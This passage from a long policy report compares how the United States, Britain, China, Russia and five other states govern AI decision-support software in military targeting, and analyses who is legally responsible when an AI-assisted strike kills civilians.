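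India's reply calls human judgement and oversight "essential" to reducing risk and complying with humanitarian law. It doesn't specify whose judgement, at what stage or with how much time, and it doesn't discuss human bias or say who is responsible for mistakes. The UN's summary of all the replies lists both excessive trust in AI and automation bias, so some other governments did raise the problem of bias. But India's reply is only about a page long, so its omissions are weak evidence about what Indian officers learn.

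Most of that page concerns international rules. India wants any regulation to govern how armed forces use AI rather than the technology itself, respect national jurisdiction, and leave developing countries free to acquire AI for civilian purposes. Its diplomats also want the talks to be based on "military reality", by which they mean that armed forces are already building AI into their doctrine and operations.

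### What Chinese diplomats promise

China set out its position on military AI in 2021, in a paper for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, China's envoy Li Song said that the country opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and called on states to follow humanitarian law and ethical norms.

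China's reply under resolution 79/239, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), is more specific about the role of people. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that states should "always regard human as the final subject of responsibility" and ensure that "relevant weapon systems" are under human control.

China's reply doesn't specify which human would be finally responsible for a mistaken strike, who could be the analyst, the colonel or the general who bought the software. It also doesn't define which weapons are relevant or what counts as control, and a planning tool isn't a weapon system. China also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, better training and domestic rules. These are recommendations to every country, so they don't show that Chinese forces already follow them.

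Chinese diplomats have kept to this position since. In Geneva on 15 June 2026, disarmament ambassador Shen Jian described military AI as an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. At a separate summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, a Chinese official promoted "human-centered" military AI, but China didn't join the summit's declaration. The United States didn't join either, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

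### Weak commanders and a strong party

The diplomatic papers don't discuss the quality of China's military commanders or the Communist Party's control over them, though both matter a great deal inside the Chinese military.

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Military writers often call it "intelligentised" warfare, meaning war in which AI is used throughout sensing, planning and command. For about a decade, the Chinese military press has also complained of the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers could have learned these things in combat. Software that assesses the battle and proposes a plan has an obvious appeal for such a force.

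This remedy is doubtful, however, because an officer who can't judge a situation without the software is poorly placed to notice when the software is wrong. Good advice from the software would improve her decisions, but she would add little protection against bad advice. If her superiors then counted her approval as human control, they would be relying on the judgement they had found lacking.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to be interested in military AI and cautious about it. The armed forces answer to the party, and commanders in larger units share authority with political commissars and party committees. AI could tighten the party's control by letting leaders in Beijing see more of a battle and direct it in more detail. It could also loosen that control if recommendations came too fast for a committee to discuss, or if neither the commander nor the commissar could explain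 them. This concern about control is an inference from how the armed forces are organised, and Chinese diplomats don't give it as a reason for keeping humans in control. If the inference is right, the party could insist on human control mainly to protect its own authority, and the resulting rules might do little for the farm workers in the wood.

### Russia names the official who gives the order

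Of the five countries, Russia states most clearly who is responsible. In its reply under resolution 79/239, it wrote that responsibility for using an AI-enabled weapon or piece of equipment rests with the official who assigns its mission and orders its use. In Russia's view, that official should understand how the system works and decide whether using it makes sense. Russia also holds states, developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions.

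If the colonel's artillery counted as such equipment, she would be responsible for the fire order. The rule fits decision support less well, because the harmful step may come before any order to fire. Nobody "orders the use" of a ranking the way a commander orders a strike, and the person who set up the ranking software may never learn what its rankings led to.

Russian diplomats support human control but define it loosely. They say a system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene and, if necessary, switch it off. Under this wording, another machine could intervene. In the same reply, they also recommend that an operator continuously monitor the system and be able to end its mission, which would put a human on the loop.

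Control can also be indirect. It can consist of limits on target types, area or duration, or of reliable engineering, realistic testing and properly trained operators. Several of these would make a loitering munition safer, but limits on area and duration do little for planning software, whose errors reach the battlefield through a human decision.

In its reply, Russia presents decision support as a safety measure. It suggests reducing risk by prioritising AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. A human would then still decide whether to fire when the AI mislabels a target, but the reply discusses human weakness mainly as something that AI can correct.

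The Russian list of human weaknesses covers the operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Hatred of an enemy's religion can lead a soldier to commit crimes, and a machine doesn't hate, but a soldier's conscience can also stop a crime. The French committee would treat an officer's misgivings as a reason to check, while the Russian list doesn't allow for the possibility that those misgivings are right.

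In a paper for the June 2026 talks, the Russian Federation (2026) came slightly closer to addressing over-trust. It claimed that its methods of control could reduce the risks described in three paragraphs of the UN report, but it cited those paragraphs only by number. The risks in two of them include excessive trust in AI and automation bias. Operator training might help with both, but the paper doesn't explain how.

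Russia adopted a concept in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use AI weapons. In its reply to the UN, Russia gave the concept's title but none of its provisions. It also said that its forces strictly observe humanitarian law and that their training covers it. These are the government's own claims, and the UN papers provide no evidence of how Russian commanders use AI.

### Whose standard of responsibility?

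Russia puts much of its effort into opposing the terms other states use. Its diplomats reject "meaningful human control", which they say has no basis in law, and object to "responsible" use, "explainability" and "reliability" as standards. Yet they also recommend making systems more reliable. They seem willing to accept reliability as an engineering aim, but not as a standard by which other governments could judge Russian weapons.

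Their main objection to "responsible" AI is that nobody has established who decides which uses are responsible, or by what criteria. They also suspect that Western states would write the rules to suit themselves and hold back everyone else. The first point is fair, because Hegseth used a single memorandum to change what the Pentagon means by responsible AI, and an outsider relying on the old meaning would have had no say in the change.

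Russia's alternative has the same defect, because each state would choose its own forms of human control. Russia also points out that the treaty rule requiring legal reviews of new weapons doesn't oblige a state to disclose the results, and it wants any information sharing to stay voluntary. Other governments would then have to take Russia's word that its controls worked, and they would have no better way to check China's promise that humans remain responsible.

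In its paper, Russia does accept future talks on AI systems that "directly support combat operations", a phrase broad enough to include the colonel's software. But it considers restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, and it wants states to decide by consensus, which would let any one government block a rule.

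## Where do the policies agree, and where do they differ?

The table compares nine states on the same six questions as before. "Not stated" means the published texts don't cover the point, though an unpublished order might.

| State | Covers decision support? | Machine errors and remedies | Human biases and remedies | Who answers? | How binding? | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
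| United States | Not in the directive; yes in later texts | Software faults, jamming, decoys; testing | Over-reliance, in doctrine; caution | Commanders | Directive for weapons; memoranda and unpublished doctrine for the rest | Combatant commanders; cabinet members only as policy-writers |
| Britain | Yes | Biased or convincing but wrong outputs; testing, withdrawal | Poorly calibrated trust; training | People identified at each stage | Internal directive with exceptions | Ministers, as approvers of risky systems |
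| Australia | Yes | Unintended bias and failure; testing, incident reviews | Not stated | One named official at each stage | Departmental policy | Strategic decisions |
| Canada | Yes | Biased data, missed rare events; expert comparison | Over-reliance; no specific remedy | Staff with defined roles | Strategy | All levels of command |
| France | Yes | Degraded functions; testing, error reports | Over-reliance; training, a right to disagree | Everyone from commander to programmer | Advisory opinion | Strategic command |
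| Japan | Yes, most strictly where AI affects weapons | Bias, malfunction; project reviews | Excessive reliance; design measures | Operators and developers | Guideline with flexibility | Not stated |
| India | Only within military AI in general | Not stated; evaluation against five principles | Not stated | Not stated | Diplomatic statement | Not stated |
| China | Only within military AI in general | Not stated; testing by level of risk | Not stated | "Human", unspecified | Diplomatic statements | Not stated |
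| Russia | Briefly, as a safety measure | Faults, unauthorised access; testing, shutdown | By cross-reference only; trained operators | The official who orders the use | Diplomatic statements; 2022 concept not disclosed | Not stated |

The last three rows have the most gaps, partly because their sources are mainly diplomatic papers. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student review for the research centre Perry World House, found that senior Indian officers want commanders to retain responsibility for lethal decisions. One of the officers was speaking to reporters, so this isn't a rule, but it suggests the Indian army has a view that India's reply to the UN left out.

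### Responsibility, trust and measurement

Eight of the nine states say in some form that humans remain responsible. India, in its reply, says only that human judgement is essential. This responsibility is easy to agree on because the law of war already holds people responsible and no ministry has to change how it works.

The eight also mean different things by it. A British approver is responsible for accepting a system's risk, while a Russian official is responsible for ordering its use. In China's policy, the "human" could be anyone. After a mistaken strike on farm workers, for example, British investigators might start with the people who approved the software, while Russian investigators might start with the officer who gave the order.

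The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Japan each warn in their own words against trusting a machine too much. Russia could be counted as a sixth, but it only cites paragraph numbers in a UN report. The warnings differ in weight. The American one is in doctrine, the Canadian one is in a strategy, and the French one is in advice that the minister may ignore. Only Britain and Japan include theirs in procedures for project staff, who build or buy the system rather than command with it.

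None of the published texts requires anyone to measure over-trust in AI. Japan's guideline comes closest, with an optional questionnaire about trust, though Britain's unpublished risk toolkit might go further. A ministry that doesn't measure over-trust can't tell whether its reviewers catch seven in ten wrong targets or only one in ten.

Ministries may have reasons not to measure, since the results could embarrass them in parliament or show an enemy where their officers are weak. Those reasons would justify keeping the results secret, but not failing to collect them.

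The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, gets even less attention. British and Canadian leaders mostly describe it as scepticism that their organisations should overcome. That doesn't help an officer decide whether her doubt about a particular label is justified.

### What an inspector could check

The policies differ in how easily compliance can be checked, and the word "must" is a poor guide to how binding a sentence is. An inspector would struggle to identify a breach of Canada's human-in-the-loop rule because the strategy doesn't give the duty to anyone in particular. In Britain, an inspector could quickly find out whether a project team had rated its ethical risks and whether an official of the right rank had approved them. Australia's records of handovers between Accountable Officers and the approvals that the American directive requires for autonomous weapons are just as easy to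 check.

These duties can be checked because each requires a particular person to do a particular thing by a particular stage. Exceptions weaken them, but if a named official has to grant an exception, an inspector can at least ask who granted it and why.

Nearly all the duties that can be checked apply before the software reaches the colonel. The policies use words such as "appropriate", "should" and "whenever possible" for what she does while looking at the icons. Russia assigns responsibility at the point of use, which determines who is accountable afterwards, but does not specify how much checking the officer must do first.

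This looseness can reasonably be defended, because no ministry can specify the right amount of checking for every battle, and a rule demanding ten minutes per target could get soldiers killed under fire. But a ministry could regulate the conditions around the decision without dictating the decision. It could set requirements that an inspector could check, such as showing confidence scores on the map or naming an officer at each headquarters who may halt a strike.

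### Detail and speed since 2024

Since 2024 these governments have issued more detailed policies and pushed for faster adoption of AI, mostly in separate documents. The 2024 British directive, the 2025 French opinion and the 2025 Japanese guideline added procedures or specific advice. In 2026 the Pentagon's strategy and the British leaders' letter called for faster adoption, while the American presidential memorandum ordered both faster adoption and standard testing methods.

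That looks like a shift from detail to speed, but some policies don't fit. Australia's policy of March 2026 is mainly about assigning duties, and France's instruction of January 2024 already aimed at faster adoption. With so few texts, the safest conclusion is that urgency grew in the US and British governments in 2026.

Detailed guidance and calls for speed can be compatible, since a ministry that plans to buy a lot of AI needs procedures for it. They are more likely to conflict when they come with different incentives. The detailed guidance mostly sets out what project teams should assess. The calls for speed come from senior leaders, and in the United States funding will depend partly on how much people use a system. A project manager facing both may well put funding first.

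### Where the shared wording comes from

Much of the policies' shared vocabulary is American. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a CSET study of US allies, Stanley-Lockman (2021) found that the United States was then the only country with ethical principles for defence AI. Many allies were trying either to follow those principles or to distinguish their own approaches from them.

In September 2020 the Pentagon also held the first meeting of its AI Partnership for Defense, which aimed to "shape what responsible AI looks like". Thirteen countries took part, including all five that now warn against over-trust, but not India, China or Russia. The discussions may have spread concern about over-trust, but Australia also took part and its policy names no human bias. It is also possible that these allies simply publish more.

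Four of NATO's six principles of 2021 closely match American ones: responsibility, traceability, reliability and governability. The phrase "unintended bias" spread further, appearing in the American principles of 2020, a US-led international declaration of 2023 and Australia's policy. Britain has a similar principle. In these texts, the phrase refers mainly to faults in the AI or its data, not to people trusting the AI too much.

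According to Stanley-Lockman, a NATO working group set up in 2020 suggested applying "meaningful human control" to planning and decision support as well as weapons. None of the alliance's six principles is called that. Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons were already using the phrase, which may have discouraged governments from adopting it.

### The Political Declaration

Japan endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The U.S. State Department launched it in February 2023 as a set of non-binding best practices, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it covers "the full range of AI applications", which would include decision support.

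The Declaration calls on states to use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. This wording places responsibility within the chain but doesn't specify where. The Declaration's call for training against automation bias is more specific than anything in the American directive revised the same year. Britain endorsed the Declaration, but its own 2024 directive doesn't use the term "automation bias".

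By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). India, China and Russia were not among them. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the endorsing states met and planned three working groups (the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024), and 58 by the end of that year.

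### The summits and the United Nations

The Declaration came out at the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). That summit also produced a more general call to action, which 57 states signed. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that calls for appropriate human involvement without specifying how much. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries signed that summit's declaration, and the United States and China both declined. China had also held back in 2024, when the United States signed, which counts against Grantland and colleagues' account of China's 2026 refusal as a consequence of America's.

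Support at the United Nations has been much broader. After the General Assembly asked for governments' views in resolution 79/239 in 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a follow-up resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it and five other countries abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

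The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. This time its delegation said the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs, explaining that it does not accept human rights law obligations in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025, *India's Explanations of Vote*).

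States that voted for the resolution were mostly agreeing to keep talking. The resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and it set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had to write a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee.

The exchanges in June 2026 covered decision-support software, which recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare reported that the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measure.

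Even so, the United States and Russia both help to fund a new centre on AI, peace and security at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), as do China, Britain and France. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said in October that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", but he was vague about what its new forum on military AI would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

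In separate talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed in November to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Even a binding accord from these talks might not cover planning software.

### What earlier comparisons found

Stanley-Lockman sorted six allies by how much they had published. She called the views of France and Australia "articulated", those of Britain and Canada "emerging", and those of Germany and the Netherlands "nascent". She excluded autonomous weapons to study other military AI, such as mission-support and intelligence software. She also left out Japan and South Korea, which had published no views.

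She found that the allies agreed on obeying existing law, keeping humans central, identifying ethical risks during design and using technical measures to reduce them. They had fewer differences, mainly in which parts of civilian AI ethics each ministry borrowed.

Stanley-Lockman acknowledged that her categories were subjective and that an "articulated" view wasn't necessarily official policy. The ranking soon became dated. Of the nine states, Britain now has the most detailed directive on decision support, and Japan has a guideline for its projects. Australia's high position rested partly on a research report that its 2026 policy doesn't list.

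Her German chapter shows how the debate over weapons can draw attention away from decision support. The foreign office, not the defence ministry, led on the subject, and the governing parties had written a ban on lethal autonomous weapons into their coalition agreement. There was much less public information about AI that advises commanders. The main document she could find was a white paper by Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute about a planned combat aircraft system. It mentioned the risk that AI-generated analyses could gain more authority in political decisions, which most of the ministries' texts leave out.

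Differences between allies matter most when they fight together. General Denis Mercier, then one of NATO's top commanders, warned in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together" (quoted in Stanley-Lockman). For example, a Canadian brigade, which must keep a human in the loop, might fight beside an Australian one whose Accountable Officer has approved a human on the loop. Both countries hold that humans remain responsible, yet the Canadians might have to refuse to join a strike that the Australian system started.

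The review by Grantland and colleagues, a preliminary student paper that UNIDIR commissioned, covers the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. Its main finding is that worry about competitors drives the adoption of military AI, even in Britain and France. That fits the recent American and British calls for speed. The students also recommend human sign-off on any autonomous decision intended to end a life.

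The review is less reliable on what the policies require, because it depends heavily on press reports and secondary sources. It cites the 2022 strategy to criticise Britain for unclear roles, but doesn't cite the 2024 directive that assigned many of those roles. Its American section omits Directive 3000.09. It also says Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, but their 2024 agreement was about keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

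Reading the official texts avoids those mistakes, but it still favours countries that publish a lot. A ministry that publishes little may train its officers well, and a detailed public directive may have little effect in a headquarters. Secret rules could fill some gaps in the table or contradict what a government says in public.

Counting states can also exaggerate how far they agree. Several of the texts draw on the same American principles, so eight similar statements about human responsibility are not all independent conclusions. It would help to compare duties instead of wording, by asking each ministry who has to check a recommendation, what information that person must see and who can stop the strike.

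## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision is wrong?

Most of the nine governments promise that humans remain responsible, but someone can be responsible for a mistaken strike without being punishable for it, because such a strike isn't always a crime. Criminal law applies to the colonel and anyone else who took part, while her government is subject to the law of state responsibility and can owe compensation even if a court acquits everyone in her headquarters.

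### The colonel's crimes and her subordinates'

Suppose the twelve shapes were harvesters and the shelling killed nine farm workers. The colonel gave the order, so a prosecutor would start with her conduct. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and so is launching an attack knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm. She did neither if she honestly mistook the harvesters for tanks. Some tribunals also accept recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but carelessness alone is generally not enough.

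A commander can also be liable under command responsibility, which covers crimes by subordinates that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This rule fits AI poorly because software can't commit a crime. If the analyst who passed on the icons made an honest mistake, he committed no crime either, so the colonel had none to prevent. The rule would matter if her staff had been recklessly approving targets without looking at them and she had let it continue.

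The promise that commanders remain responsible therefore means less in criminal law than it seems to. The colonel's superiors can still discipline or remove her for poor judgement that no court would punish.

### Precautions before anyone sees a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military.

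Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty applies at every stage of using the software. Before classification and location, someone decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for sorting them, and picks the features that mark a target. If a technician sets the colonel's map to show everything that scores above 50% instead of 80%, the risk to civilians has changed before she looks at it. Wolf points out that lawyers have mostly discussed the operator's time, knowledge and biases, although some precautions are outside the operator's control.

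What is "feasible" depends on circumstances, so a colonel under fire can do less checking than one who could wait. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot deliberately shorten the time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. If that reading is right, a headquarters that imposes a ninety-second deadline without military need has a legal problem of its own.

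### What a reasonable commander may believe

Courts must judge a commander's decision by the information she had when she made it, not by what investigators found later. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) trace this standard to the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. He had ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his judgement fitted what he knew at the time.

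The standard also covers how a commander uses her information. In the Galić case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The colonel is not guilty just because the targets she took for tanks were harvesters, but she can't ignore a drone picture that shows a harvester's cutting blades. Commanders still have a lot of latitude, and *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the standard as relatively subjective.

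Trabucco and Larsen see two problems with a recommendation that nobody can explain. The colonel can't tell how the system reached it or confirm that the system worked as intended. She can't see a human analyst's reasoning directly either, but she can ask him why he thinks the shapes are tanks, and she may know how often he has been wrong. With opaque software, she has to rely on its record in similar conditions and on other sources. A label from a model that tested well in wooded farmland, together with a matching radio intercept, could be a reasonable basis for a strike, but the same label from a model tested only in desert probably wouldn't be.

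Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend telling Danish commanders how their systems were trained and tested and what risks those systems carry. They also argue that a commander who reasonably doubts a system's reliability must stop using it at once, even if higher command has ordered its use.

Better software could also make the standard stricter. A commander might one day have to explain why she didn't consult a tool that would have recognised the harvesters. Trabucco and Larsen expect demand for certainty to grow, which might make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting.

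Proportionality is even harder to delegate to software. Suppose the system predicts four civilian deaths. Deciding whether that is excessive requires predicting what the strike would achieve and judging its value. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI could reduce this judgement to arithmetic. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths that helps determine how a force handles a strike. If the cutoff is five, a strike predicted to kill four civilians might go ahead without anyone asking whether the target is worth four lives.

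### Ninety seconds at 02:47

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article in 2026 about a commander who has to apply these rules quickly. An ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building the intelligence picture behind the recommendation. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

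The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the ally's staff, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

The article criticises published Australian doctrine for setting no standard for authorising a strike that AI has recommended. It accepts that the reasonable commander test still applies, and that an Australian commander answers to Australian law regardless of who built the tool, so the gap is more in procedure than in law. It proposes a matrix that would set a procedure for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, and leaves the defence department to fill in the 45 cells. It doesn't ask Australia to adopt meaningful human control, which 42 states supported in a joint statement in September 2025.

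The article also offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each. This would at least give the colonel the percentage missing from her map. Another requires a second authority for riskier strikes. A third gives the legal officer five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The scenario allows thirty seconds, or six per question, so the script would work only if the staff had gathered the answers beforehand or the commander could extend the deadline.

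A published procedure would help a court decide what was reasonable, and it would help an officer who had followed it. But it could also make bad practice look reasonable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 followed training that contributed to the mistake.

### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. It is unclear whether planning software counts as a means or method of warfare. Dorsey and Bo note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that legal debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons.

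The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes four tests, which Trabucco and Larsen summarise. Could the system make it harder for a state to obey the law of war? Is it integral to military decisions? Does it provide intelligence that a commander can act on, rather than just display information? Is it meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield, even indirectly? The colonel's image model would probably pass all four. A program that schedules the brigade's fuel deliveries might fail the last two.

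Trabucco and Larsen reply that procurement could deal with many of these concerns, because a ministry already tests a system before buying it and could add a legal review designed for software that isn't a weapon. They concede that software which skips an Article 36 review may get less scrutiny under the law of war. This matters because a test can show that 15% of the "tank" labels are wrong, but someone with legal training has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable beside a village. If the tailored review included that decision, it would matter much less whether the software was reviewed under Article 36 or during procurement.

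A single review may not be enough either. The Cove article calls for Australia to decide when a supplier's update, retraining or replacement of a model should trigger another review. Such a rule could mean several reviews a year under the Pentagon's plan to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of release.

### When the state answers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the government of the farm workers' families could bring a claim against the colonel's government even if no officer was found guilty. The claim could still fail, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the law of war.

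A similar question arises when a state begins armed action by mistake. Suppose a warning system misreads two passing warships as an imminent attack, and the government sinks them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, addresses such errors in a policy brief published by Erskine in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. She argues that they will probably be wrongful under international law unless the state made "an honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or has another legally recognised excuse.

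Deeks calls this area of law nascent. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could be read as leaving no room for mistakes. But after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for using force if it mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree.

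Under Deeks's standard, the state would have to show that its belief was reasonable, not only that the president was sincere. When the belief rests on AI, its reasonableness depends partly on work done years before the crisis. Engineers may have trained the system badly, an enemy may have corrupted its data, or it may have reacted unpredictably to another country's system. A government that skipped testing or left the data unprotected would struggle to show that the resulting mistake was reasonable.

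Deeks therefore advises Australia's defence department to write contracts that give it clear information about a supplier's data, training methods and known limitations. She wants leaders to give clear instructions about when machines may use force, and officials to be open about their reviews of AI errors. She also warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so machines should be more accurate than the people they replace.

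### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Drinkall traces this idea, known as the "responsibility gap", to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. In a well-known example from Robert Sparrow, a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. If the commander could neither control nor foresee what it did, blaming them seems unfair, and nobody else is obviously to blame.

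Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies to civil emergencies. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened as a moral matter, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody who was in a position to prevent the harm. A conviction would fill only the first gap, and the colonel's successor would still not know why the model mistook harvesters for tanks.

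*The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow by arguing that the commander who activated the weapon could have left it off, and so had control and can be blamed. The argument seems even stronger for decision support, because a human acts after the machine makes a recommendation. Trabucco and Larsen likewise conclude that an Israeli commander couldn't escape culpability for civilian deaths by pointing to a system's recommendation, because people at several levels had authorised the target.

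But blame usually requires a reason to expect the harm, as well as control. If someone rewires a light switch so that it starts a fire, the person who presses it controls the switch but has no reason to expect a fire. The reasonable commander standard excuses a colonel in that position. Existing law is sufficient in the sense that it gives a court a way to decide whether she is guilty. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will be found guilty, and it didn't before AI. AI may make it more common for no one to be guilty, by spreading a decision across more people who each know a small part of the relevant information.

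Critics also worry that the wrong person will be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human nearest the system takes the blame for failures elsewhere, especially if the required approval was only a formality. Officers may also try to shift blame onto the AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to an AI that seems objective.

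*Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests a practical remedy for both, which is to log each decision along with what the operator could see when approving it. Investigators could then distinguish an officer who ignored a warning from one who never received it.

### The people who fit the software into the headquarters

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the term "integrators" for the people who make decisions such as leaving the percentages off the colonel's map. They include project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface specialists who fit an AI system into an organisation. They work between developers, who often know little about war, and users, who often know little about AI.

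Müller and colleagues write about decisions to start a war, but much of their argument also applies at brigade level. Integrators get little attention when they do their job well, and the people they serve usually outrank them. A general or minister can overrule an integrator's safeguard or end the integrator's contract, so the integrator may keep quiet about a problem. If an integrator makes the system too restrictive, a powerful user may bypass it.

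Müller and colleagues give the Signal chat of March 2025, in which senior American officials discussed planned strikes in Yemen, as an example of missing integration. The encryption worked, but an official accidentally added a journalist because a phone had stored the journalist's number under the wrong contact. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger of discussing the strikes on an ordinary phone and a public app.

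They want integrators to join a project before anyone builds the model, receive mandatory training and talk regularly with users. They also call for codes of conduct with accountability rules. Those rules should protect integrators who object as well as assign blame. Otherwise, engineers will become the crumple zone, taking the blame instead of officers.

### One strike, five people

In a slightly different version of the river-line story, the colonel is asleep and has left a major to approve strikes, with orders to answer within ninety seconds. The supplier has warned the ministry that 40% of the model's "tank" labels are wrong when vehicles are under trees. An integrator put that warning in the manual but removed the percentages from the map after officers complained of clutter. The minister had cancelled a woodland trial to get the system into service by spring. The major sees twelve icons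 and approves a strike that kills nine farm workers.

| Person | What they knew | Criminal liability | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Twelve icons, no percentages | Unlikely | Discipline, a damaged career |
| Colonel | Two false alarms the day before | Possible if she was reckless | Loss of command |
| Integrator | The supplier's warning | Very unlikely | Loss of job or contract |
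| Supplier | The 40% error rate | Very unlikely | Contract dispute, lost sales |
| Minister | That there had been no woodland trial | Unlikely | Questions in parliament, perhaps resignation |

The major is the easiest person to blame and had the least information. At the supplier's error rate, about five of the twelve icons were likely to be wrong, but nobody had told him that. His best defence is that a reasonable officer would have believed the map. But he didn't ask for a drone picture, which is the weakest point in his case unless ninety seconds was too short to get one.

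The colonel set the deadline and knew about the false alarms. If she suspected that the system was failing near trees and kept the deadline anyway, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. If she thought the false alarms were just bad luck, she was probably only careless.

The integrator's choice of what to display mattered more than anything the major did that night. On Wolf's reading, the force should have taken precautions when the integrator made that choice. But Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who configured a map months earlier may not be one of them.

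The supplier's honest warning would help it in most courts. American law can shield a military contractor from claims over a faulty design if the government approved the specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier that had hidden the 40% figure would be in a much worse position.

The minister risked other people's lives to meet a deadline, but that isn't normally a crime. A parliament could punish him for it if members learned that he had cancelled the test, but they might not find out if the ministry kept its test records secret.

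The state is the most likely to be held legally responsible, because its officials had the warning that the major didn't. If the ministry had required the map to show "60% under trees" beside each icon, the major would have had a reason to call for a drone, and the farm workers might have lived. If he had still approved the strike, it would have been much easier to say who was to blame.

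## Are the policies followed in practice?

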